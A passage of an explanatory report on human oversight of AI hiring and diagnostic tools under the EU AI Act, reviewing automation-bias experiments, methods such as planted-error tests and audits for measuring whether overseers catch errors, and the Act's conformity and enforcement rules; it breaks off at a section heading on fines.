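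In the European Commission's Joint Research Centre experiment that the EDPS cites on company loyalty, professionals with money at stake behaved differently. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, showed 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany 12 pairs of applicants each. From each pair, the professionals had to choose one person to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed addition task or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

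About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" AI that considered both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two AIs at the same low rate. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

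Although the professionals rejected much of the advice, it still affected whom they chose. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians. The pay scheme may have contributed, because the professionals earned more if they picked a strong performer, and the generic AI predicted performance more accurately than the fair one. An employer that rewards recruiters only for filling vacancies with productive people creates a similar incentive.

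The two experiments' results may differ because participants in the American one had little reason to prefer one qualified candidate to another. Participants in the European one saw differences in education, income and interview scores, and many had their own preferences. They followed the generic AI more often when its recommendations matched those preferences. People may therefore rely on advice most when they have no view of their own or when the advice confirms their view.

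### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medical cases usually have a correct answer, so researchers can count how often wrong advice misleads someone. In a 2025 experiment on rare blood diseases, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors gave a diagnosis, tried again after seeing a language model's answer, and tried a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, their second diagnosis often stayed the same or got worse, even though they tended to rate these answers as neutral or poor. Seeing the reasoning did not reduce the effect. The size of the effect is very uncertain, with a confidence interval for the odds ratio that runs from about 6 to more than 5,000.

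In an earlier experiment, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals each read 200 knee scans for a torn ligament, once with AI advice and once without, two weeks apart. Their average accuracy was 87.2% without the AI and 96.4% with it, but they still made 290 mistakes with its help. In 132 of these, or 45.5%, the clinician had read the scan correctly alone and then followed a wrong AI diagnosis.

The AI was wrong in about 9% of the 8,000 readings, and the clinicians still reached the right diagnosis in roughly two thirds of those, so about a third of the AI's errors got past them, not 45.5%. Wrong advice misled them 132 times, while correct advice put them right 833 times. Clinicians and AI together were also right more often than the AI alone. The experiment, often cited as evidence of automation bias, is also an example of oversight working fairly well.

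Before the clinicians started, the researchers explained how accurate the AI was and showed them some of its mistakes, and the screen displayed a confidence level beside each diagnosis. The researchers also warned them about low-confidence cases, yet wrong advice misled them most often when the AI's confidence was only 25%. None of the twenty clinicians interviewed afterwards believed that the AI had misled them. Recruiters whose employer asks whether they rely too much on their software may also give sincere but wrong answers.

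Experience helps overseers catch AI errors, but only up to a point. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
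|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The AI was simulated, and after its first ten suggestions it was wrong far more often than the hiring software, which is wrong in 5% of the rejections it recommends. The result is still a concern for the employer, because frequent errors give people more chances to become suspicious, and a recruiter may read 19 correct rejections before she meets a wrong one.

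Wrong AI advice can also leave people worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made accurate decisions much more likely, but incorrect advice reduced accuracy below what participants achieved without AI. According to the review, people also defer to AI more when an answer is hard to check.

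### Whether the person improves on the system

Gaube and colleagues cite work by Green and Chen (2019) as evidence that human oversight can itself introduce errors and bias. The best-known overview of how people and AI perform together is a 2024 meta-analysis of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues. Its main finding, as Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) report in *Humanwashing*, was that combinations of people and AI did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations lost performance in decision-making tasks and gained in creative ones. They also tended to lose performance where the AI was better than the people, and to gain where it was not.

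A person working with AI can do worse than the better of the two would alone, yet still do better than the person would alone. A hospital may want to know whether AI makes its doctors more accurate, but an employer that appoints recruiters to oversee software needs to know whether they make the software's decisions more accurate, which is harder once the software is good.

Later trials with language models fit this pattern. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. A later trial found a modest improvement in decisions about patient care. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues (summarised in *AI Consilium*, 2026), doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources,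 whether they used it as a first or second opinion. But doctors working with AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone. Reviews from the same year also find that language models help doctors on average, though the effects vary widely and favourable results may be more likely to be published.

So there is stronger evidence that AI helps people than that people help AI. The knee scans are an exception, since the clinicians improved on a system that was more accurate than they were alone. They could do this because they and the AI often made different mistakes. A recruiter can help for the same reason if she reads the column that the software missed, but if she only has time to skim the software's summary, she will probably repeat its mistakes.

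### What the overseers lacked

Sterz and colleagues proposed in 2024 that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, relevant knowledge, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. These conditions help explain why the participants failed in different ways.

Participants in these experiments always made the final choice, yet they still followed wrong advice, so recruiters need more than the authority to override. Outside the laboratory, overseers often lack even that power, as did the Polish job-centre advisers whose managers discouraged overrides. Gaube and colleagues warn that an organisation can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

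Lack of knowledge explains more of the errors. In the knee experiment, wrong advice misled clinicians without sports medicine training about 4.5 times each, and experts 1.6 times each. In interviews after the European experiment, professionals said they received no feedback on whether their decisions or the AI's were right, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Without this feedback, someone can review rejections for years and never learn which ones were wrong. AI assistance may also make the knowledge harder to gain. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on office work in which people who had fluent AI assistance felt they understood the material well but learned the least.

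Overseers sometimes lack a clear standard for what counts as an error. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) asks whether an overseer would be bound by the provider's interpretation of fairness. A provider might consider its software fair if men and women are rejected at equal rates, while a recruiter cares whether equally qualified applicants get the same chance. They could disagree about many rejections without either being careless. The paper concludes that this makes automation bias hard to prove, and that expert testimony is probably the only workable evidence for now.

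Self-control here means being able to act on one's own judgement. Participants in the American experiment who considered the AI's recommendations poor still made different choices after seeing them. For well-paid jobs, they were much less likely to pick mostly White candidates when the AI favoured non-White candidates. This looks like a failure of self-control, but it may also be a lack of self-knowledge, because people can't resist an influence they don't notice. Tiredness and time pressure would make either problem worse.

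The fourth condition, fitting intentions, was not always met in the European experiment. Some professionals overrode the fair AI to choose the kind of applicant they preferred. In interviews, participants described themselves as representatives of their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. More training in how the software works would not correct this and might help a biased recruiter justify her overrides. Employers therefore need to review overrides as well as approvals, and to say explicitly that preventing discrimination is part of the job.

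### Green's argument against requiring oversight

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, turned findings like these into an argument against the laws themselves. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, published in 2022, Green concentrated on public agencies, but the reasoning applies to employers as well:

1. Governments allow the use of risky algorithms on condition that people oversee them.
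2. This protects the public only if the overseers can notice and correct the algorithms' errors.
3. People are generally unable to do this.
4. The requirement nevertheless makes the algorithms look safe, so agencies can adopt flawed ones and avoid responsibility for the harm.

The conclusion is that oversight requirements "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms", in a passage that *Humanwashing* quotes.

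The clinicians corrected about two thirds of the AI's errors on knee scans, so the third step is too strong if it means that people can never oversee an algorithm well. But it is well supported as a warning that naming an overseer does not make oversight effective. The American experiment and the mammogram study both had a human in the loop for every decision, and oversight was still unreliable.

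The fourth step is about institutions, so laboratory experiments can't settle it. Robodebt is one case that fits, because staff were formally responsible for checking debt notices but had targets that pushed them to send the notices out. The law can also encourage companies to add a person for show. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems where a human played a role. *Humanwashing* points out that this gave companies a reason to describe a system as having a "human in the loop" without explaining what the human did.

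Defenders of the AI Act can reply to Green that Article 14(2) makes oversight a last layer of protection, on top of the requirements on accuracy, data and risk management. Gaube and colleagues also place oversight within a larger system of risk management, because it cannot deal with every risk. This is a good reply if the earlier layers are strong. But for most Annex III systems the provider checks its own compliance, and the Act sets no general minimum for accuracy, so a weak system could reach its overseers with more errors than anyone can handle.

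Another reply is that removing the overseer would remove a safeguard, even if a poor one. Suppose the employer's recruiters catch only one in five of the 225 wrong rejections each month. If the employer would use the software anyway, the recruiters keep 45 people in the running who would otherwise have been rejected.

Green could answer that this is the wrong comparison if the promise of oversight is what made the software acceptable. Without that promise, the employer might have kept reading all 6,000 applications carefully, and the 180 people whose rejections the recruiters missed would also have stayed in the running. The disagreement depends partly on what organisations would do if they could not promise human review. The safeguard reply is stronger for a company that has already decided to automate, while Green's argument is stronger for a government that can still refuse to allow the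 system.

Some designs also make overseers better at catching errors, so the law could require those designs instead of abandoning oversight. The strength of this argument depends on how well they work.

### Explanations

Many remedies have little evidence behind them. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a survey of reviews, finds that the reviews mostly recommend remedies without evaluating whether they work, although individual experiments have tested some.

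Explanations of the AI's output are among the most studied remedies, with mixed results. Jabbour and colleagues tested them with more than 450 clinicians, according to MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*. *AI Consilium* reports that biased AI advice reduced the clinicians' accuracy and that visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found a more promising result with written explanations. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked without AI, and the others received advice from GPT-4, an older model, in one of three formats.

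| Advice | Change in accuracy compared with no AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | Up 5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | Up 2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Up 12.2 points | 30% |

The last column of the list shows how often radiologists followed the first diagnosis when it was wrong. The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

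Spitzer and colleagues conclude that a model's step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct its errors. Their figures only partly support this. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with little or no explanation. They did better overall with the reasoning, but some of the benefit may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. The benefit remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct, but it was no longer statistically significant when they looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong.

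The radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses followed wrong advice most often, even though seeing alternatives might be expected to make people think. A vendor therefore can't assume that a longer or more balanced explanation makes recruiters more critical.

*Trusting the Tool* cites research that may explain the mixed results. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A recruiter can easily check "Forklift licence: not found" when it appears next to a link to the part of the CV that the software searched. Checking a paragraph about the applicant's "limited alignment with the role" would take almost as long as reading the CV, and a busy recruiter may accept it because it sounds reasonable.

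### Training and deciding first

General warnings seem to be of limited help. The clinicians in the knee experiment had received training on the AI's errors but still followed some of its least confident diagnoses. The experiment had no untrained group, so it can't show how many mistakes the training prevented. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites other work suggesting that doctors may benefit more from language models when they also receive training in AI.

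The American hiring experiment tested something similar to unconscious bias training. Before choosing candidates, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. They appeared about 13% more willing to select people who did not fit the stereotype for the job. However, this was only a trend, and no direct comparison between groups was statistically significant, so employers should not rely on such a test to protect applicants.

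The evidence is better for asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites an experiment in which measures of this kind, called cognitive forcing functions, reduced over-reliance. However, some doctors in the blood disease experiment did worse after seeing a biased answer, even though they had already given their own diagnosis.

Deciding first also works only if the employer allows time for it. A recruiter with 30 seconds for each file may enter "reject" as her provisional choice every time, just to reach the next screen. *Check the box!*, an experiment on selecting job applicants with AI, found that how thoroughly people checked the AI's advice affected the quality of their decisions, and that both the technology and how the organisation arranges the work affect automation bias.

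### Withholding weak advice

Another option is to hide the AI's answer when it is likely to do more harm than good. In the knee experiment, the AI was more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them on 16 of the 200 scans. Hiding its diagnosis for those scans would have reduced the number of times it misled someone from 132 to 77. The clinicians would have lost 27 useful corrections, but their total mistakes would have fallen from 290 to 265. These estimates come from a simulation based on the same readings, so the method might work less well on new scans.

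*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, another simulation study, finds that withholding some predictions helps when the person is better than the AI, but that showing all of them works better when the AI is better. A vendor therefore has to compare the software with recruiters on a given type of CV, such as those with columns, before deciding whether to withhold recommendations for that type.

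## Measuring whether overseers catch errors

To find out how many of the 225 wrong rejections its recruiters catch each month, the employer has to test them.

### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check whether an organisation meets the AI Act's oversight requirements. In one, an auditor turns Article 14 into a checklist, with items such as whether there is a stop button and whether overseers know about automation bias. This is inexpensive and quickly shows what is missing, but it doesn't count errors.

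In an experiment, overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice wrong outputs, override them correctly and intervene when necessary. Researchers can also compare two screen designs or two kinds of training. Such experiments give direct evidence of how effective oversight is, but Langer and colleagues warn that they are expensive, require expertise in user studies and may produce results that don't carry over to other settings. It is also unclear how often an organisation should repeat the tests, for example after every software update or change of staff.

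They suggest combining the two, with an experiment where the checklist leaves doubt. For the ranking software, it will nearly always leave doubt.

### The dispute over a threshold

Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and definitions of "effective" oversight differ. The EDPS calls oversight effective if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, expect effective oversight to reliably reduce the system's risks. Recruiters who caught 20 of the 225 errors might meet the first definition, but probably not the second.

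Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if the organisation justifies it afterwards. A legal minimum would prevent this, but a single figure is unlikely to suit both CV-screening software and an insulin pump. A company could also meet the minimum by testing its overseers on easy errors.

An organisation can avoid the hindsight problem by setting its own threshold before it tests. *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, advises documenting target accuracy rates and acceptable tolerances in the test plan. The employer might decide, for example, that its recruiters may miss no more than 45 wrong rejections a month, which would mean catching 80% of the 225. A supervisor could still consider 80% too low, but the employer couldn't choose a threshold afterwards to fit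 its result.

### Detection, wrongful overrides and overrides

Three rates describe what the recruiters do with the software's recommendations:

- **Detection rate** = wrong outputs that overseers correct ÷ all wrong outputs
- **Wrongful override rate** = right outputs that overseers change ÷ all right outputs
- **Override rate** = all outputs that overseers change ÷ all outputs they review

Suppose the recruiters review all 4,500 recommended rejections, catch 60% of the wrong ones and mistakenly reverse 4% of the right ones.

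| Software's recommendation | Recruiter keeps the applicant in | Recruiter confirms the rejection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejection | 135 | 90 | 225 |
| Right rejection | 171 | 4,104 | 4,275 |
| Total | 306 | 4,194 | 4,500 |

The override rate is 306 ÷ 4,500, or 6.8%. The recruiters rarely reverse a correct rejection, but there are 19 times as many correct rejections as wrong ones, so more than half of the overrides are mistakes.

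Someone who overrode 6.8% of the files at random would have the same override rate but would catch only about 15 of the 225 errors. The override rate therefore proves little by itself, unless it is zero. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing it. If managers set a target of, say, 5%, recruiters can meet it by overriding the machine on a few borderline files every day. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining correction rates with reviews of individual cases, because a high rate does not necessarily mean good oversight.

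The detection rate is more informative, but a recruiter can raise it simply by becoming more suspicious. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) separates suspicion from skill with a measure from signal detection theory, called sensitivity:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(wrongful override rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. For the recruiters, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(4%) is −1.75, so d′ is 2.0. Someone who overrides at random has a d′ of 0.

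| Recruiters | Detection rate | Wrongful override rate | d′ | Wrong rejections left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the example | 60% | 4% | 2.0 | 90 |
| Overriding at random | 6.8% | 6.8% | 0 | 210 |
| Equally skilled but more suspicious | 80% | 12% | 2.0 | 45 |

The more suspicious recruiters meet the employer's threshold, but they also pass about 350 more unsuitable applicants to the next step each month. That may be worthwhile if the next step is a short phone call, but not if it is a day of interviews.

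A company can also raise its reported detection rate by leaving out errors in files that nobody read. Suppose recruiters read only the files with warning signs and a small sample of the rest, and those files contain about 144 of the 225 errors. If they catch 60% of those, they correct 86, or 38% of all the errors. The employer should report 38% rather than 60%, and should count an error as caught only if the correction reached the applicant's file before the rejection went out.

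### Testing with planted errors

In real files, nobody knows in advance which recommendations are wrong, so a tester can plant errors and count how many the overseers find.

Airport X-ray machines already test screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into images of passengers' bags and recording whether the screeners notice. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) on aviation security requires the pictures to be realistic and bans any warning that one is coming. The system must be able to store each screener's results for at least a year. If it uses pictures of whole bags, it must also provide reasonable assurance that no screener sees the same one twice within 12 months.

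In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The screeners' scores predicted how well they did in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners, but only if the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than one in ten on average.

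A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first impression. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if the score has consequences for the person. By the formula they use, a test would need roughly 170 images to reach 0.8 and 390 to reach 0.9. An employer should therefore not discipline a recruiter over a few missed test files.

**Choosing the cases.** The employer can model its test files on errors the software has already made, such as missing a licence in a side column or misjudging a foreign certificate. Two experienced recruiters should first judge each file without seeing the software's recommendation, and the tester should use only the files they agree on. Easy errors make overseers seem better at catching mistakes than they are. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), a test of AI systems that review scientific papers, the first planted errors were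 too basic to be useful, and making better ones required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. Similarly, a test file for recruiters could include a software summary that leaves out two years of relevant work.

The test also needs files in which the rejection is right, or it can't measure wrongful overrides. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses clean copies of papers for this purpose and grades its planted errors as subtle, clear or blatant. The employer could make two versions of one CV, one with a valid forklift licence and one with an expired licence, and give them to different recruiters.

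The test files should arrive at random times through the normal queue and look like any others. Recruiters should know that the employer runs such tests, as the airport screeners did, but not which files are tests. The employer should replace the test files regularly, because recruiters may tell each other about them.

**Avoiding harm.** The files should belong to invented applicants, so that nobody loses a job because of a missed error. The email system should block all letters to these applicants. The tester should keep them out of interview slots, the hiring statistics and any data the vendor uses to improve the software. Using only a test environment, as AESIA advises, is safer if the employer can't reliably separate the invented applicants from the real ones. But recruiters in a test environment know that someone is checking their work and may read more carefully.

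The number of planted errors can affect how many real errors people catch. In an experiment reported in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), 290 people looked for cancerous cells in images of blood cells. Some were test images, and people learned the right answer after judging each one. The others were ordinary images, 20% of which showed a cancerous cell. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among the test images from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the ordinary images but raised more false alarms.

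A test in which half the rejections are wrong would therefore probably overstate how well recruiters catch errors when one in 20 is wrong. Adding 100 planted errors to a month's 4,500 files raises the share of errors from 5% to about 7%, and spreading them over two months keeps it at about 6%. If regular tests make recruiters more alert, the employer has a reason to keep running them at a low rate, since the benefit may fade when the tests stop.

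If the recruiters catch 60 of the 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is about 50% to 69%, so they may be catching anywhere from 113 to 155 of the 225 real errors. Testing with 400 planted errors would narrow the interval to about 55% to 65%. If one of three recruiters catches 20 of 33 errors, her interval is 44% to 75%, which is too wide to compare her with her colleagues. These intervals account only for chance, so if the planted errors are easier to catch than the real ones, the true rate may be below the whole range.

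*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a test in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

### Auditing real decisions

Testers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, so the employer needs to audit a random sample of real decisions to find others. An experienced recruiter should judge the sampled files without seeing the software's recommendation or the first recruiter's decision.

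Checking all 306 overrides at four minutes each takes about 20 hours and shows that 135 were right. The 4,194 confirmed rejections are too many to check every month, so the auditor reads a random 10%, which takes 28 hours. If 90 of the 4,194 are errors, the sample of 419 will contain about nine. From nine, the auditor can estimate only that the recruiters missed roughly 50 to 170 errors in total, which puts the detection rate between 44% and 73%. Combining several months of audits gives a better estimate.

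If an auditor finds no errors in a sample, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of files sampled. For 140 files, that is 2.1%, or about 90 people among the confirmed rejections. Recruiters who miss 90 errors a month would pass such an audit about one time in 20, so an employer that kept drawing new samples would eventually get one with no errors. Someone outside the recruitment team should draw the sample, and the employer should record its size and method in advance.

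Auditors make mistakes too, and one who wrongly objects to 1% of the correct rejections would add about four false findings to the nine real ones. A second person should therefore check every file the auditor flags. The employer should also reopen the applications of people it has wrongly rejected, even if the original vacancy is no longer open.

Audits need to sample rejections separately. The ICO observes that a hiring manager may weigh up a successful candidate's application properly but reject another with a click because of a low score. An average over all decisions would hide this difference. Complaint counts cannot replace an audit. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes that people may not know how to object or may fear that objecting will count against them.

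### Review times and stop drills

Review times are easy to collect from the log and can show that oversight is impossible. If the recruiters needed four minutes a file in the vendor's tests and the median is now 20 seconds, the employer can tell that something is wrong without planting errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on patent examiners, who get less time for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

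A long review time doesn't prove that anyone read the file, because a recruiter can leave a CV open while she answers emails. If the employer sets a minimum time, some people will wait for it to pass and then click through without reading. The employer should therefore use review times only to flag reviews that were suspiciously short.

People's ability to stop the system also needs testing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests using exercises to measure how long people take to halt a system. In one exercise, the employer could make the software appear to reject every invented applicant with a foreign degree, then record how long the recruiters take to press "stop recommendations" and whether any letters would have gone out in the meantime.

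### The software alone and the recruiters alone

To find out what the recruiters and the software each contribute, the tester can divide comparable files at random, so that the recruiters judge some with the recommendation and some without, and then score the software by itself on the same files. Suppose that without the recommendation, recruiters would keep in 80% of the applicants whom the software wrongly rejects, and still wrongly keep in 4% of the others. For the 4,500 files, the results would be:

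| Who decides | Suitable applicants rejected | Unsuitable applicants kept in | All wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 225 | 0 | 225 |
| Recruiters with the software | 90 | 171 | 261 |
| Recruiters alone | 45 | 171 | 216 |

The recruiters' review lowers overall accuracy, raising total errors from 225 to 261. It saves 135 people from a wrong rejection but also keeps in 171 unsuitable applicants. This is worthwhile if a wrong rejection is at least 1.3 times as bad as an unnecessary interview. Since Article 14 is meant to reduce risks to people's rights, the harm to applicants should normally weigh more than the employer's time. A vendor that reports only overall accuracy could make useful oversight look harmful.

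More worryingly, the employer would be paying for software that makes its recruiters worse at their job. Those who see its recommendation miss twice as many suitable applicants as those who don't, even though a full review takes as long as reading the files without it.

A vendor can easily rig this comparison by testing its product against tired recruiters who have 30 seconds for each file. Both groups should have the same time, training and mix of files.

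### Results by group of applicants

An average detection rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 60 of the 225 wrongly rejected applicants have foreign certificates, and the recruiters catch 18 of those 60 errors and 117 of the other 165. The overall rate is still 60%, but it is 30% for applicants with foreign certificates and 71% for everyone else.

A general test may miss this. If 27 of its 100 planted errors involve foreign certificates and the recruiters catch eight, the interval for their catch rate in that group runs from 16% to 48%. The employer should therefore plant more errors for the groups it is most concerned about. Invented applicants are useful because the tester can change only the applicant's name or the certificate's country, without collecting sensitive data about real people. The tester should also compare wrongful overrides across groups, since recruiters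 may give some groups the benefit of the doubt more often.

Equal detection rates do not guarantee equal treatment. If the software wrongly rejects 10% of one group and 5% of another, and the recruiters catch 60% of the errors in both, people in the first group are still twice as likely to be wrongly rejected after review.

### When to redesign the oversight or withdraw the tool

The employer wanted its recruiters to catch 80% of the errors. The interval from the test, 50% to 69%, is entirely below that target, so the employer should change the oversight. If the interval had included 80%, the employer would have needed more test files before deciding.

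The change should depend on where the recruiters fail:

- If they do well without the recommendation and badly with it, the employer should ask the vendor to show the recommendation later or withhold it for some types of CV.
- If they do badly either way, they may need training or clearer job criteria.
- If they do well in a test environment and badly in the normal queue, they probably need more time.

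The vendor can also make the software more accurate. If it halved the number of wrong rejections and the recruiters still caught 60% of them, about 45 would remain, the same number as if the recruiters caught 80% without the update. But people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, so the employer would have to test the recruiters again after the update.

The employer should withdraw the software if the recruiters do no better than someone overriding at random, or if they still miss the threshold after a redesign and a second test. It should also withdraw the software if recruiters working alone make better decisions in the same time and no redesign changes that. Even if recruiters catch most of the errors, the employer should withdraw a tool that is wrong too often. In its checklist, the EDPS treats a frequent need for human intervention as a sign that a system is unsuitable for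 use. If the errors fall mainly on one ethnic group or on women, the employer should suspend the software at once, because waiting for a second test could mean another month of discrimination.

A withdrawal can be partial. The employer could have recruiters read the files of applicants with foreign certificates without the software's recommendations, and keep using the software for other applicants while testing continues.

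## Proving compliance and the consequences of failing

An employer that tests its recruiters can choose to withdraw a faulty tool. From December 2027, an authority will also be able to order hiring software off the market and fine the vendor or the employer. Before selling the software, the vendor must gather evidence that it complies, but usually nobody outside the company checks that evidence first.

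### What the provider has to prove

Before the first sale, the vendor of the ranking software has to:

1. write the technical documentation
2. carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the software against the Act's requirements
3. sign an EU declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for the result, and add the CE mark
4. register itself and the software in the EU database

Annex IV of the Act requires the technical documentation to assess the human oversight measures the system needs, including the technical measures that help deployers interpret its outputs. For a CV-screening tool, tests in which recruiters looked for planted errors would be better evidence than screenshots of an override button. The documentation would report how long the recruiters spent on each CV and what share of the errors they caught.

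The European Union now lets small and medium-sized firms, and "small mid-caps" just above that size, use a simplified form for the documentation. The vendor must keep the documentation for ten years after the software goes on the market and repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the software.

The database entry for hiring software is public and includes the instructions for use. A trade union could therefore read which checks the vendor told employers to carry out and ask an employer whether it does them. Systems for policing and migration go into a restricted part of the database, and operators of critical infrastructure systems register nationally.

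### Who carries out the assessment

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III system other than biometrics, such as hiring or credit scoring | The provider |
| Biometric system that fully follows harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Other biometric system | A notified body |
| Product regulated under Section A of Annex I | Whoever the product's own law requires |

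A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. For biometric systems meant for the police or immigration authorities, the market surveillance authority normally does the assessment instead. If the duties applied today, a vendor of facial recognition software would need an outside assessment because most of the standards are unfinished.

The vendor of the ranking software doesn't need an outside assessment and judges its own evidence of compliance. It checks its quality management, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements and confirms that it developed the software as documented.

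Self-assessment is common in EU product law, and it spares vendors from waiting for an outside body whenever they substantially change their software. But a toy manufacturer can assess its own product only if it follows harmonised standards covering all the safety requirements. A vendor of hiring software can assess its own product without following any standard, so it has much more freedom to decide what "effective" oversight means.

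The assessment of an insulin pump under medical device law will also have to cover human oversight. The Digital Omnibus temporarily allows notified bodies that already assess such products to examine the AI too, if they have shown that they are competent and independent enough. They must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties for regulated products begin.

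### Who checks afterwards

Each member state must appoint at least one market surveillance authority to enforce the rules. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists their powers, which include remote monitoring and access to providers' documentation, data sets and source code. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach, such as a rejected applicant, can complain to an authority.

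If an authority finds that a risky system breaks the rules, it can order the company to correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it from customers. The company has at most 15 working days to comply. If it doesn't, the authority can ban or restrict the system.

Authorities can demand source code only when documents and tests have not been enough, and the code would reveal little about human oversight. A recruiter who overlooks an applicant's forklift licence may have had a confusing screen or only 30 seconds to read the file. To find out which, an authority would need the vendor's user tests, the employer's logs and the number of files each recruiter handles.

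National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority. An equality body investigating why applicants with foreign certificates were rejected could ask for the employer's error rates by group, if that authority holds them or can request them.

The European Commission's AI Office supervises some systems instead of the national authorities. If a company builds a hiring assistant on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office supervises that company, including the interface it provides for human oversight. A national authority supervises an unrelated employer that uses the assistant, including how the employer staffs that oversight. The national authority can ask the AI Office to examine the company that built the assistant, and the office has four months to say whether it will. The AI Office can inspect premises,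 question staff and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on companies that don't cooperate.

### How ready the authorities are

Member states should have appointed their authorities by 2 August 2025. In March 2026, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list of national contact points included only eight of the 27 countries. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, reports that by 17 June nine countries had appointed both a market surveillance authority and the authority that approves notified bodies. Another 12 had made partial progress and six had appointed neither.

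Germany followed on 29 July, when a new law made the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) its market surveillance authority and the place to send complaints. Denmark's position is less clear. The Future of Life Institute lists a Danish authority under a law in force since August 2025, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a newspaper article from 6 August, reports that the country still lacks a national supervisor. The institute's entry is easier to check because it names both the law and the agency, but it doesn't show that the agency was ready to handle complaints.

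Countries also organize supervision differently. Cyprus has one authority for everything, while Ireland has given market surveillance to 15 existing bodies. An employer that recruits in several countries should find out which authority supervises hiring software in each.

The authorities still have a year before the duties for Annex III systems begin. The Act requires them to have adequate staff and money, but an appointed authority may still lack either. An authority will need people who understand software and people who can evaluate an experiment with recruiters to judge oversight.

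### The fines

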